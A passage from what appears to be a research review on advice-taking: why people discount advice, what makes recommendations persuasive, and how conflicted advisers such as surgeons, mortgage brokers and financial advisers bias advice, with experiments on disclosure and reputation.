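Participants may have worried that advisers would misread their own results. Advisers weren't rewarded for good recommendations, and 11% of those who had seen 25 rounds recommended the wrong option. But six of those ten mistakes were close calls, where choosing the wrong option makes little difference. Advisers' mistakes therefore probably justify only a small part of the discount.

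People also differed widely, which the average bid doesn't show. The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to an adviser's experience compared with seeing the same results themselves. Of the 79 people whose beliefs changed consistently enough to estimate this, 44 gave the adviser's experience no weight. Another 17 treated each of the adviser's observations as worth, on average, between about four and five of their own. An average weight of 0.39 could likewise come from everyone moving 39% of the way toward the advice, or from 39% of people adopting it completely while the rest ignore it.

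People can also fail to recognise good advice. Cooper and Kagel (2016), in *A failure to communicate*, studied signalling games, in which one player's move can reveal private information to another. Earlier work had found that teams of two did better in these games than the "truth wins" benchmark, under which a team solves any problem that its abler member could solve alone. To find out why, Cooper and Kagel let one person advise another without any discussion. Advisees played more strategically if their adviser did, but they fell well short of the benchmark. Many advisers who played strategically didn't recommend it, and many advisees didn't follow sound advice. These advisees had no score showing that the advice was sound, so they had to follow the reasoning themselves or trust the adviser, and many evidently did neither.

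### Why people follow advice more readily in some experiments

The experiments in which people followed advice readily asked them to do different things from those in which they discounted it.

| Experiments | Did participants answer before the advice? | What they decided | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çelen and colleagues | No | How far to lean towards one of two actions | Leaned towards the advice in 74% of decisions |
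| Krügel and colleagues | No | Whether pushing the stranger was right | Opposite recommendations moved answers 43 to 59 points apart |
| Sergeeva and colleagues | Yes | A rating from −10 to 10 | About 58% moved towards a bare verdict, often only slightly |
| Studies pooled by Bailey and colleagues | Yes | A number | Moved 39% of the way on average |
| Ronayne and Sgroi | Yes | Whether to replace their own answers | Accepted better answers 75% of the time |

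People may discount advice because they have already committed to an answer. In the two experiments where people followed advice most readily, participants had not given an answer before they saw the advice. Ronayne and Sgroi also found that people prone to the sunk-cost fallacy (sticking with something because of the effort already spent on it) were less willing to switch. They predicted that the least prone would accept better answers more often than the most prone, by 21 percentage points in the coin task and 16 in the puzzles. A general measure of stubbornness did not predict switching. But people prone to this fallacy may differ in other ways, and none of the experiments in the table randomly assigned some people to answer first.

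Çelen and colleagues' players received advice before they saw their own number, so they had no opinion, stated or unstated, to weigh it against. Yet players in the same position leaned towards the previous player's action in only 44% of decisions. Having no opinion may make people easier to influence, but it can't explain why advice influenced them so much more than actions did.

The form of the answer probably explains a good deal, because a choice between two options leaves no room to move part of the way. For example, people's inclinations to approve of pushing the stranger might be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with everyone above 0.5 approving. Advice would count as 1 if it favoured pushing and 0 if it opposed it. If everyone moved 39% of the way towards the advice, those who started above 0.18 would approve after advice to push, but only those who started above 0.82 would approve after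 advice not to. The approval rates would therefore be 82% and 18%, a gap of 64 percentage points, although nobody would have moved even halfway.

That is a little larger than the gaps Krügel and colleagues found. People's real inclinations are unlikely to be so evenly spread, so the match is partly luck. But the example shows that opposite recommendations can sharply divide people's choices even when everyone discounts the advice as much as usual.

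Uncertainty also affects how much weight people give advice. When Bailey and colleagues looked at advisers whose descriptions gave no hint of their quality, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with one correct answer, such as the distance between two cities. They moved 55% of the way on subjective or uncertain questions, such as stock forecasts. This may help explain why moral advice was so influential. But a difficult question can still have a definite answer, so these figures don't show that difficulty alone increases the weight of advice. In Ronayne and Sgroi's coin task, participants had no reason to value their own guesses, yet they refused better ones 28% of the time.

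### How far the weight changes with the quality of advice

People who discount advice might still tell good advice from bad. To judge whether they adjust enough, we need to know how much weight each adviser deserves. If the two people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises squared error is

best weight of advice = (advisee's typical error)² / [(advisee's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

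If the driver is typically off by 30, a friend who is typically off by 15 deserves a weight of 0.8, one off by 30 deserves 0.5, and one off by 60 deserves 0.2. Similarly, *Context of advice*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, notes that averaging one's own estimate with an expert's is still egocentric discounting, because the expert is more accurate.

Bailey and colleagues found a much narrower range. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. By the formula, moving 48% of the way is right for an adviser about as accurate as oneself, and 32% is right for one whose errors are about one and a half times as large. So people treated advisers who seemed good roughly as their equals. They may not have distinguished between poor and neutral advisers at all.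 Bailey and colleagues found a small difference in one analysis but treat the two as equal in their discussion. They suggest that people worry more about an average adviser's mistakes than they value the chance of good advice, and so treat average advisers much like bad ones.

These figures concern how good the adviser sounded. Bailey and colleagues could determine how accurate the advice was for only 35% of their results, and they left accuracy out of their main analysis.

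The number of advisers should also affect how much weight people give to advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight of them. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, two advisers together should get a weight of two thirds, and eight should get eight ninths.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, varied the adviser's accuracy. In their first experiment, 46 participants watched moving dots for half a second and marked the direction in which they thought some of the dots were moving together. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They did 54 rounds with each of seven advisers, one adviser at a time. After every round they saw the correct direction,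 so they could learn how accurate each adviser was.

Participants gave the advisers' answers a weight of 0.36, although the advisers were on average about as accurate as they were. The weight stayed below 0.5 even for an adviser who was right about 20 percentage points more often than the participant. This adviser raised participants' accuracy by 16 points, but it was still 6 points below the adviser's own, so they would have done better to copy the adviser every time. The best use of the available information would have added a further 12 points.

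Participants responded to accuracy, but too weakly. The researchers' estimates imply that an extra 20 points of accuracy raised an adviser's weight by about 0.06, when it should have raised it by about 0.17. An extra 20 points of average stated confidence also raised the weight by about 0.06, even if the adviser was no more accurate.

Participants made the same errors in a second experiment, even though Zonca and colleagues told them before each set of rounds how accurate and confident both they and the adviser were. Not knowing the adviser's quality therefore doesn't explain the errors. The adviser was openly artificial and the researchers attributed no intentions to it, so participants had little reason to suspect a trick or worry about losing face.

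People can discount advice overall and still respond too little to differences in its quality. Someone who gives every adviser a weight of about 0.4 gives too little to the best advisers and too much to the worst. There is better evidence that people underweight good advice than that they overweight bad advice. In Zonca and colleagues' first experiment, an adviser about 20 points less accurate than the participants did not make them less accurate, and they came within about a point of the best achievable result. The clearest evidence of overweighting bad advice is that Schultze and colleagues' participants moved towards advice they knew was useless, though anchoring may explain that.

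People seem to respond best to an adviser's merit when they see it as a score and must accept or reject the whole answer, as Ronayne and Sgroi's participants did. Even then, the response varied by task. For each correct answer by which the adviser outscored the participant, the acceptance rate rose by about 8 percentage points in the coin task but only about 1 point in the puzzles.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, defends discounting by arguing that people bring to the laboratory habits they need elsewhere, where trusting too readily can be very harmful. A driver who has met a dishonest mechanic may be wary of all advice about cars, including an honest friend's. Such caution could explain why people give advice little weight on average. It explains less well why people who know an adviser's accuracy adjust so little to it, or why they give more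 weight to an adviser who merely expresses more confidence.

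## Why being advised moves people

People usually give advice too little weight. Yet the same content sways them more when someone recommends it than when they see it as an observed action or an arbitrary number. At least six mechanisms could explain this extra influence, and they have different implications for what happens when the advice is bad.

### Assuming that the adviser thought again

Çelen and colleagues suggested that players followed advice more readily than others' actions because giving advice makes people rethink the problem, perhaps out of a sense of responsibility or concern for their reputation. A mechanic, for example, may recheck a diagnosis before telling a customer to pay for a rebuild. A customer who knows this has good reason to trust the recommendation more.

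The players in Çelen and colleagues' game treated advice as informative. Those whose turn came later relied more on advice, as they should have, but not more on earlier players' actions. The researchers could also explain the difference between advice and actions with a model in which players allow for other people's mistakes. But they did not vary how carefully advisers thought, or ask players what they believed about this.

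In the experiment where people bid more for data than for advice, Schotter, Nyarko and Sopher found that participants on average treated advice as containing little information. The inference account could still explain this result, because these advisers, unlike Çelen and colleagues', had no financial stake in giving good recommendations. Participants may have inferred that advisers with a stake would be careful and that those without one would be careless.

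If this mechanism is at work, people will follow bad advice as long as they believe the adviser put effort into it. They should stop once they learn otherwise.

### Letting the adviser do the work

Someone with a competent adviser can skip the effort of working out which option is best. *Expert Financial Advice Neurobiologically “Offloads” Financial Decision-Making under Risk* (Engelmann, Capra and colleagues, 2009) looked for signs of this in the brain. The researchers scanned 24 people, mostly undergraduates, as they made 224 choices between a certain payment and a lottery. The lottery prize was 1,000 units of laboratory money, worth $16, and the chance of winning ranged from 1% to 99%. At the end, the researchers drew one choice at random and paid out on it.

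On half the trials, the screen showed which option Charles Noussair recommended. Noussair was an economist at Emory University and one of the paper's authors. Participants had read about his degrees, publications and consulting for NASA and the Federal Reserve. He recommended any certain payment of 200 or more. If the certain payment was lower, he recommended whichever option paid more on average. This rule was poor for lotteries that were likely to win. For example, it meant recommending a certain 600 over a 99% chance of 1,000, which is worth 990 on average.

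Participants chose the option the adviser favoured on 72.8% of trials when they could see his recommendation and on 64.1% when they couldn't. The advice therefore changed about nine choices in a hundred, far fewer than if participants had always followed it.

The scans showed a larger difference. Without advice, activity in several brain regions varied with the size of the certain payment or with the value of the lottery. With advice, the researchers found no region where activity varied with the lottery's value, and regions associated with thinking about other people's intentions became more active. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that participants had "offloaded" the calculation of value to the expert.

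Besides the small sample and the single expert, there are two other reasons for caution. First, the researchers selected most of the brain regions because those regions tracked value without advice, then checked whether they responded less with advice. Regions selected this way will tend to look less responsive with advice by chance alone. Second, the effect on choices is uncertain. One method of estimating how participants weighed probabilities showed a clear shift with advice, but a second gave an estimate less than half as large and easily consistent with no shift.

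Participants' decision times are also hard to reconcile with the idea that they followed advice to save effort. The reported times, combined across choices that matched the advice and choices that didn't, average about 3.5 seconds whether or not the advice was visible. People who had stopped calculating should have decided faster, unless they spent the time they saved thinking about the expert.

If people follow advice because they have stopped calculating, they will miss even mistakes they could easily have caught. Not calculating can still be sensible when little is at stake. Taking 600 instead of the 99% lottery cost a participant $6.24 on average if that choice was the one drawn for payment, but less than three cents after accounting for the chance that it would be drawn.

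### Relief from a hard choice

Advice can also end an unpleasant decision. Krügel and colleagues suspected that participants in the footbridge experiment found the advice plausible because they had already followed it. If people follow advice because it gets them out of a dilemma, they will accept bad advice as readily as equally definite good advice, and then overrate the advice they followed.

Some of Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that rejecting advice is uncomfortable. Participants took an average of 4.6 seconds to choose against the expert and 3.2 seconds to choose with him. But even when they couldn't see his recommendation, choices that differed from it took 4.1 seconds and those that matched it took 3.2, so most of the gap comes from the choices themselves. Participants also had more activity in the left anterior insula, a region often linked to risk and negative emotion,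 when they ignored the expert. However, he recommended every certain payment of 200 or more, so ignoring him often meant gambling, and the gamble could have caused the activity. Even if rejecting advice is unpleasant, that doesn't show that people accept advice to escape a hard choice.

### Sharing the blame

An advisee who follows a recommendation and gets a bad result can blame the adviser. An employee might therefore rather be wrong after following a consultant's advice than be wrong alone. This effect should be strongest when mistakes are serious and other people will judge the decision.

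The best-known evidence comes from Harvey and Fischer's *Taking advice* (1997). They gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others, then stopped giving them feedback and offered advice instead. All participants took more advice from advisers more experienced than themselves, as people trying to improve their accuracy would. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, as though they were reluctant to reject help completely.

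Harvey and Fischer also found that experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, and concluded that these participants appeared to be sharing responsibility. The desire to be accurate doesn't easily explain this alone, because the best weight to give advice doesn't depend on how important the judgment is. But people who normally give advice too little weight may consider it more carefully when a mistake would be serious, which would produce the same pattern even if they weren't thinking about blame.

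A direct test would hold the stakes constant and vary whether the person judging the outcome will know about the advice. If people want someone to share the blame, they should follow advice more when that person will know about it. They should then follow even bad advice, as long as the adviser looks respectable enough to serve as an excuse.

### Confidence to take risks

Many investors pay for financial advice even though it often does worse than a simple market benchmark. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) proposes that people are too anxious to take financial risks alone, and that a trusted adviser makes an investment seem less risky to them. On this account, they then take risks that pay off on average, and the adviser charges for the reassurance. This could explain why investors pay for advice even when they are not mistaken about its performance.

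Suppose, using invented figures, that an anxious saver keeps her money in an account paying 2%, while shares would return 6% on average. With an adviser who charges 1%, she buys the shares and keeps 5% on average. She earns less than if she had bought the same shares herself, but more than the 2% she would have earned without the adviser.

*Are Financial Advisors Money Doctors or Charlatans?* (Sun, Gibbert and colleagues, 2016) tested the account by asking people online to choose repeatedly between two boxes. The safe box paid a fixed amount and the risky box paid an amount that varied from round to round, which participants had to learn by trying them. In the first experiment, with 721 participants and 100 rounds, most could click on a picture of an adviser for a free recommendation. Some advisers recommended the risky box and others the safe one. The researchers also varied whether the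 risky box paid more, less, or the same on average as the safe one.

Compared with before participants asked for advice, being told to take the risk multiplied their odds of choosing the risky box by about five, and being told to play safe multiplied their odds of choosing the safe box by about 2.8. Someone who had been choosing each box half the time would choose the risky box 83% of the time when advised to take the risk, and the safe box 73% of the time when advised to play safe. The difference was similar whether or not the risk was worth taking. Participants did not rate advisers as more helpful when their advice was right, although a group without advisers showed some ability to tell which box was better.

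These results fit the money doctors account, but the two recommendations differed in more than risk. The adviser who favoured the risky box claimed that it would return more in the long run, which is a good reason to choose it if your bonus depends on total earnings. The adviser who favoured the safe box promised only a secure payoff, even when the safe box paid more. Participants also decided whether and when to ask for advice, so any change in their choices after asking also reflects anything they learned from the boxes in the meantime.

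In a second experiment with 387 participants, some were only told to choose a particular box, without reasons. They followed advice to choose the safe box, but advice to choose the risky box did not make them choose it more often. When the advice came with reasons, the risky advice again had the larger effect. Sun and colleagues describe the advice with reasons as more trustworthy, and conclude that people need to trust an adviser before taking a risk. But the reasons also included the fact that the risky box would return more in the long run, which was true in this experiment, and participants may simply have responded to that.

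In the third experiment, 104 participants watched one adviser recommend an obviously better box and explain why, while another recommended the worse one without explanation. The participants then moved on to new boxes, and the advisers began to charge. When both charged the same, 20 of the 23 people who bought advice chose the adviser with the better record. When that adviser charged twice as much, 27 of 36 buyers still chose that adviser. The researchers had created trust by letting one adviser perform well, so this shows that people will pay for a good record. It can't show that people trust advisers regardless of performance, the more surprising part of the money doctors account.

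Advice may also make people more cautious. The expert in Engelmann and colleagues' study favoured caution, and his advice seemed to make participants value lotteries less when the chance of winning was very high. If advice gives people confidence in the way Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny propose, it helps those who are too timid to take a good gamble but harms those whose adviser steers them into a bad one.

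### Advisers who show trust

In *Trust is a two-way street*, Haran and Weisel (2025) found across five studies with 1,599 participants that people followed advisers who had trusted them, even when the advice deserved little weight.

Four of the studies began with a trust game. The future adviser received ten points, which were worth money, and could send the participant either all ten or only one. The researchers tripled whatever the adviser sent, and the participant could later return some of it. Sending all ten showed that the adviser trusted the participant to share. The participant then made a series of judgments with advice from the same person.

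In one study, participants saw a grid of coloured cells for one second and judged which of two colours was more common. The adviser had seen it for eight seconds. When the adviser disagreed with them, participants switched to a trusting adviser's answer 62.5% of the time and a distrusting adviser's 37.6% of the time.

Another study varied how much the adviser knew. Participants had to estimate the average of 100 numbers after seeing ten of them, and the adviser had seen either 20 or five. The best weight to give the advice was 0.72 for the better-informed adviser and 0.31 for the other. People with a trusting adviser gave good advice too little weight and poor advice too much. People with a distrusting adviser gave good advice far too little weight and poor advice about the right amount. Trust raised the weight people gave to both good and poor advice, so it improved decisions only when the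 advice was good.

The adviser's choice in the trust game was weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Participants knew that advisers had no information about them individually and earned money for being accurate, whether or not anyone followed the advice. Yet across the three studies that Haran and Weisel combined, participants credited trusting advisers with about one more accurate answer out of eight than distrusting advisers, although both gave the same advice. Participants may have taken trust as a sign of competence, or they may have followed the advice for some other reason and justified it afterwards, as the relief account would predict.

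To find out what mattered about the trust, Haran and Weisel changed who had shown it and to whom.

| What happened in the trust game | Weight after distrust | Weight after trust |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser trusted or distrusted the participant | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| The adviser trusted or distrusted someone else | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Someone other than the adviser trusted or distrusted the participant | 0.57 | 0.62 |

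The difference in the last row could be due to chance, so being trusted does not seem to make people more open to advice in general. The middle row shows that people also respond to trust shown to others, which they have no reason to repay.

The last row is a rough baseline, because these advisers had shown neither trust nor distrust. Participants gave them an average weight of about 0.60. They gave trusting advisers about 0.05 more and distrusting advisers about 0.15 less, so the effect may be mainly a penalty for distrust.

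Repayment may still play some part. In a final study, 202 employed people in Israel read about a senior colleague who either did or did not trust them to lead a presentation, and who later recommended a job candidate. Those he had trusted said they were more likely to follow his recommendation. They also rated him as more competent and felt more inclined to do something for him in return, and both responses were associated with following his advice. But Haran and Weisel measured these attitudes and did not manipulate them, so they could not show that either one led people to follow the advice. In the trust games, participants who returned more points were generally no more likely to follow the advice, which is evidence against simple repayment.

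Insinuation anxiety is the fear that rejecting advice will signal distrust of the adviser. Like the wish to repay trust, this social pressure can make people follow advice they privately doubt.

### Learning whom to trust without feedback

People often have to judge an adviser without finding out who was right. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) propose that people then rely on agreement, trusting an adviser more if the adviser agrees with them and less if the adviser contradicts an answer they feel sure of.

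This can work well. If the driver is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, then on a choice between two options

chance of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A driver who is right 70% of the time will agree with a mechanic who is right 80% of the time in 62% of cases, and with one who is right 60% of the time in 54%. She can therefore identify the better mechanic without learning which repairs were right. The signal is weak, though, because a 20-point difference in accuracy becomes an eight-point difference in agreement. It disappears if she is only guessing, since she would then agree with everyone half the time.

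She should hold a disagreement against the mechanic far more when she is confident in her own judgment. If she has a 95% chance of being right about a repair and disagrees with the mechanic, who is right 80% of the time, the probability that the mechanic is wrong is 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%. If her own chance of being right is only 55%, that probability is 0.11 / 0.47, or about 23%.

In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers. Only half the volunteers learned whether their final answers were right. Both groups came to value advisers who were more accurate and whose expressed confidence better predicted their accuracy.

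The method fails when people share the adviser's mistakes. Suppose the driver's brother learned about cars from the same unreliable manual as she did and makes exactly the same errors. He is right 70% of the time and always agrees with her, so she will trust him more than the mechanic, who is right 80% of the time. But her brother's agreement leaves the chance that she is right at 70%, while the mechanic's independent agreement raises it to about 90%. In later experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung linked the advisers' errors to the participants' own and found that people without feedback judged advisers differently from people with it, in the ways this reasoning predicts.

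*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* points out that people already tend to be overconfident, and that advice matching their first opinion can make this worse.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Of the six mechanisms, only inference directly links following advice to the quality of the advice, and it is rational if the advisee's beliefs about the adviser are reasonable. Trust based on agreement is a form of inference, but it assumes that the matching opinions were formed independently, which people may never check. Following advice to save effort is rational when the effort would be a greater burden than the mistakes it would prevent. Following advice to share blame may serve an employee well but lead to worse decisions for the employer. Relief and the wish to repay trust don't depend on whether the recommendation is good, although people may have other good reasons to want peace of mind or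 a friendly relationship. Added confidence doesn't depend on it either, since it can encourage both good and bad risks.

Several mechanisms can operate at once, so an experiment to isolate one would have to change its trigger while keeping the advice and its accuracy the same.

| Mechanism | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | How long the adviser spent on the problem, as advisees know | People follow more when the adviser took longer |
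| Saved effort | How much work it takes to check the advice | People miss more errors as checking becomes harder |
| Relief | Whether people rate the advice before or after deciding | Those who follow it rate it higher afterwards |
| Shared responsibility | Whether those judging the outcome will know about the advice | People follow more when others will know |
| Confidence | Whether the advice favours risk or safety, with equally strong reasons | Advice to take a risk has the larger effect |
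| Relationship | Whether the adviser will learn what the advisee decided | Trusting advisers lose some of their advantage when the decision is private |

In the coin-toss test of the say-so reading, participants know that the recommendation is random. Researchers could add these changes to that test too. If participants followed the recommendation more when they could blame the adviser, or when the adviser would find out what they chose, the result would be hard to explain as a response to evidence.

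## How advisers slip their own interests into advice

An adviser who gains when a client makes a particular choice can profit from her trust while giving good advice most of the time. That good advice gives the client a sound reason to stay, and she follows the occasional self-serving recommendation along with the rest.

### One self-serving recommendation among ten

Suppose a client follows ten recommendations from a financial adviser. Nine are honest, and each gains her 10 on average. The tenth costs her 20 on average, and the adviser makes it because the seller pays a commission of 15. In total, the client gains 90 and loses 20, so she ends up 70 ahead on average.

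If she would have gained nothing without advice, she is right to keep the adviser. An adviser who was honest all ten times would have gained her 100, but she can't choose that adviser unless she can tell the two apart. If a share s of the recommendations is self-serving, her average gain from each one is

10 × (1 − s) − 20 × s = 10 − 30s

A client gains on balance from an adviser's recommendations until a third of them are self-serving, so an adviser can cheat a client quite often and still be worth having.

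The client can't easily spot the bad recommendation because honest advice sometimes fails too. Suppose every recommendation either gains 20 or loses 30. Honest ones lose 20% of the time and self-serving ones 80% of the time, which gives the averages of 10 and −20. Over ten recommendations, a client whose adviser is always honest has two losses on average, while this client, who gets one self-serving recommendation, has 2.6. Honest recommendations account for 1.8 of those losses, so there is a 69% chance that any given loss came from honest advice. She would need to follow about 370 recommendations to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, that she was losing more often than she would with honest advice.

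She would learn much faster if she knew which recommendations paid a commission, because she could compare those with the others. This is one of the main arguments for making advisers disclose their conflicts of interest.

The adviser also has to decide whether the commission is worth the risk. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, use a model by the economists Levitt and List in which people weigh the moral cost of an act against its financial benefit. Applied to this example, the self-serving recommendation is worth making if

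commission > moral cost + (added chance of losing the client × value of her future business)

Suppose the adviser's moral discomfort is equivalent to losing 3, and the client's future business is worth 60. The adviser then gains from taking the commission of 15 as long as it raises the chance of losing her by less than 20 percentage points. A client who left after any loss would deter this adviser, but she would also leave an honest adviser after five recommendations on average. If she instead left only when at least five of the ten recommendations lost money, she would leave an honest adviser about 3% of the time and this one about 7% of the time, and a difference of about 4 percentage points is far too small to deter the adviser.

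### Where bad advice is hardest to detect

In the example, the client at least sees her losses. With some services, buyers can't judge the quality even after using them. Economists call these credence goods, and they include much of what doctors, lawyers and mechanics sell.

*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) takes an example from the surgeon and journalist Atul Gawande's reporting on McAllen, a Texas town with very high medical costs. Uncomplicated gallstone pain usually goes away by itself or with medication. Gawande heard that surgeons there were increasingly operating anyway, which earned them an extra $700 per operation. A patient whose pain stops after an unnecessary operation thinks the operation worked. She doesn't find out that the pain would have stopped without it, and may even recommend the surgeon to her friends.

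A surgeon who recommends an operation has also diagnosed the problem it is meant to solve, and a mechanic may inspect an engine and then offer to rebuild it. In both cases, the person who tells the client what she needs will profit from supplying it. Separating the two jobs can help. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, give the example of estate agents, who have an incentive to price homes low so that they sell quickly. A seller can pay a fixed fee for a valuation by another agent who won't handle the sale.

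Advisers can more easily put their own interests first when clients rarely find out whether the advice was good. Robertson cites the economist Joseph Stiglitz's account of American mortgage brokers before the 2008 financial crisis. Brokers were supposed to work for borrowers, but lenders often paid them too, and they earned most by steering borrowers into the riskiest loans. Most people take out only a few mortgages in their lives, and a bad one may not cause trouble for years. By then the broker has long since been paid, and a borrower who can't keep up the payments may blame interest rates or the loss of a job rather than the broker's advice.

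These accounts show that advisers had a motive and an opportunity, but not how often the money changed their advice. Some surgeons may recommend more operations because they sincerely believe more patients need them. Researchers can investigate the effect of money with audits, in which people with a known need visit real advisers and record the advice they get. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler cite an audit of financial advisers by Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) as evidence that conflicts of interest can bias advice.

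Schwartz, Luce and Ariely found in 2011 that dental patients were more likely to receive unnecessarily expensive treatment the longer they had been seeing their dentist. Sah and Loewenstein cite this as a reason to seek a second opinion. The finding also fits the worked example, since a loyal patient is less likely to leave over one doubtful recommendation. But patients who stay with the same dentist for years may differ from those who switch, such as by caring less about price.

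Experiments can test more directly whether incentives change advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited passers-by and randomly made half of them advisers. Each adviser recommended one of two lotteries, A or B, to a stranger. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred A. Only two of 27 advisers recommended B when they received a prize whichever lottery the stranger chose, but 77% recommended it when they received a prize only if the stranger chose B and didn't have to reveal this. Advisers in the second group rated A as more attractive, so most of them probably knew they were giving bad advice.

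### Telling clients what they expect to hear

An adviser can also keep clients by agreeing with them. *The Expert and the Charlatan*, by Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, tested whether agreement would attract people even when a better adviser was available. Participants in the UK answered 11 multiple-choice questions about economic policy. The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least 70% of the academic economists they surveyed agreed on it.

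After each question, participants saw the answers of two computerised advisers. The researchers called them the Expert and the Charlatan, but participants didn't see these names. The Expert gave the correct answer 85% of the time in most sessions. The Charlatan gave whichever answer had been most popular with ordinary people in an earlier survey in Greece, and was right on six of the 11 questions. Participants knew that one adviser was more accurate, but not which one. They then chose one adviser to answer all the questions for them, and earned £0.80 for each correct answer. At 85% accuracy, the Expert would get 9.35 answers right on average, so participants who chose the Charlatan would earn about £2.70 less.

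Participants overwhelmingly chose the Charlatan. This was a reasonable mistake when they knew nothing about how the advisers worked, because agreement is usually a sign of accuracy and the Charlatan agreed with most of them more often than the Expert did.

In a second experiment, Alysandratos and colleagues explained how the Charlatan chose its answers and told participants that 63% of people in the survey, on average, had given the popular answer. A typical participant should therefore have expected to agree with the Charlatan 63% of the time. On average, participants answered about 47% of the questions correctly. Someone with that record would agree with the Expert when both were right or when both happened to pick the same wrong answer:

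chance of agreeing with the Expert = 0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 / 3 = 0.426

She should therefore have chosen the adviser who agreed with her less, but most participants chose the one who agreed with them more. By the same formula, that choice makes sense only for people who think they would answer more than about 73% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence may partly explain it.

In the last stage, participants learned the correct answer after each question and could switch advisers whenever they liked. They moved towards the Expert, but slowly and only partly. Clients who get much less feedback would presumably switch even more slowly.

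The experiment shows how an adviser with something to sell could win clients from a better adviser by giving popular answers whenever no commission is at stake. It doesn't show a conflict of interest at work, because the Charlatan had nothing to gain and participants saw only its answers, without credentials or reasons.

Agreement doesn't always attract clients, though. In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) asked 307 people in Toulouse to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A robot adviser told participants which colour had been drawn. Each robot was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right only half the time). The first advice in each round was free. Participants then decided whether to buy advice from the same robot about a second draw. This advice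 cost 5 points in most rounds, and a correct guess earned 500.

Participants did not learn the colour of the first ball before deciding, so the advice was their only clue to the robot's quality. If seven balls were green, a perfect robot would say "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. A robot that said "green" therefore had a 58% chance (0.7 / 1.2) of being perfect, and one that said "blue" had a 38% chance (0.3 / 0.8). In the version with one robot and seven green balls, buying more advice was worthwhile only if the robot had said "green".

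Participants bought advice just as often after hearing "blue". About half of the participants the researchers asked did not change their opinion of the robot after its first message. But when participants had advice, they tended to follow it, whatever they thought of its quality.

This seems to conflict with the success of the Charlatan, but people have opinions about economic policy and usually have none about a ball in a jar. Bregolin and colleagues point to a randomised trial that Schoar and Sun published in 2024, in which people rated financial advice more highly when it matched their own views on how to invest. The Charlatan's clients were also choosing between two rivals, while Bregolin and colleagues' participants mostly decided whether to buy from one robot. Flattery may work best when clients already hold a view and use it to compare advisers.

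A self-interested adviser would still benefit from the behavior found in the ball experiment, because clients who use advice without asking how good its source is will treat a self-serving recommendation much like an honest one.

### Disclosure and the quality of advice

The most common remedy is to make advisers disclose their conflicts of interest. In principle, a client who knows about a commission can give the recommendation less weight. For example, the American Medical Association's ethical code requires a physician who partly owns a facility to say so when referring patients there. "Sponsored" labels in chatbots serve the same purpose.

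The best-known evidence against this remedy comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore. As Deck and Tracy describe the experiment, advisers estimated the value of the coins in a jar and passed their estimates to clients, who earned money for guessing accurately. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more the higher the client guessed. They exaggerated even when clients didn't know about the conflict, and far more when clients did. Clients made some allowance for this, but not nearly enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

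Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave a client worse off, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a jar holds $20 in coins. An adviser who hides the conflict says $24, and a client who trusts him is off by $4. An adviser who has disclosed the conflict says $30. The client deducts $4 because of the warning and guesses $26, so she is off by $6. She was right to be suspicious, and if the adviser had still said $24 after the disclosure, the same deduction would have given her the correct answer.

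Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that disclosure gives advisers a moral licence. Having warned the client, they feel free to look after their own interests and expect the client to do the same. In the adviser's calculation above, this reduces the moral discomfort of giving biased advice. Disclosure could also increase that discomfort by exposing the adviser to scrutiny, so it could make advice more or less biased overall.

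Advisers in the coin experiment had no future business to lose. Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to see whether it would restrain them. Their 72 participants played 29 rounds as advisers or clients. In most rounds, clients chose between two advisers after seeing each one's average rating from one to five stars. The chosen adviser earned $0.75, and another $0.50 if the client picked jar A over jar B. Clients received the value of the jar they picked but learned the other jar's value only to within $2, so it was hard to be sure whether the advice had been good.

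When clients didn't know about the extra $0.50, Deck and Tracy found no systematic bias towards jar A. When clients did know, advisers overstated jar A's value, and clients again didn't fully allow for this. Clients who expect self-serving advice may punish it less in their ratings, so disclosure could weaken that deterrent as well as advisers' moral reluctance to exaggerate. The experiment was fairly small, with three groups of 12 people for each version. It also favoured honesty, because being chosen was worth more to advisers than the commission. Advisers who earn most of their income from commissions may be harder to restrain.

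Disclosure doesn't always make advice worse. Sah and Feiler cite three studies in which it improved advice. According to Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, it can do so if advisers face sanctions or deal with the same client repeatedly. In their own lottery experiments, disclosure didn't significantly change how often advisers recommended the worse option. The rate was 77% without disclosure and 88% with it in the first experiment, and 76% and 64% in the fifth. But these advisers could only recommend A or B, so they couldn't exaggerate in the way that advisers estimating the value of a jar can.

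The first experiment did find another sign of moral licensing. Advisers whose client picked B could choose either lottery for themselves, in private. Among those who had recently been made to disclose their interest, 62% took the better lottery, compared with 33% of the others. The advisers who had not disclosed their interest may have wanted to believe that B was a good choice. The difference was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance.

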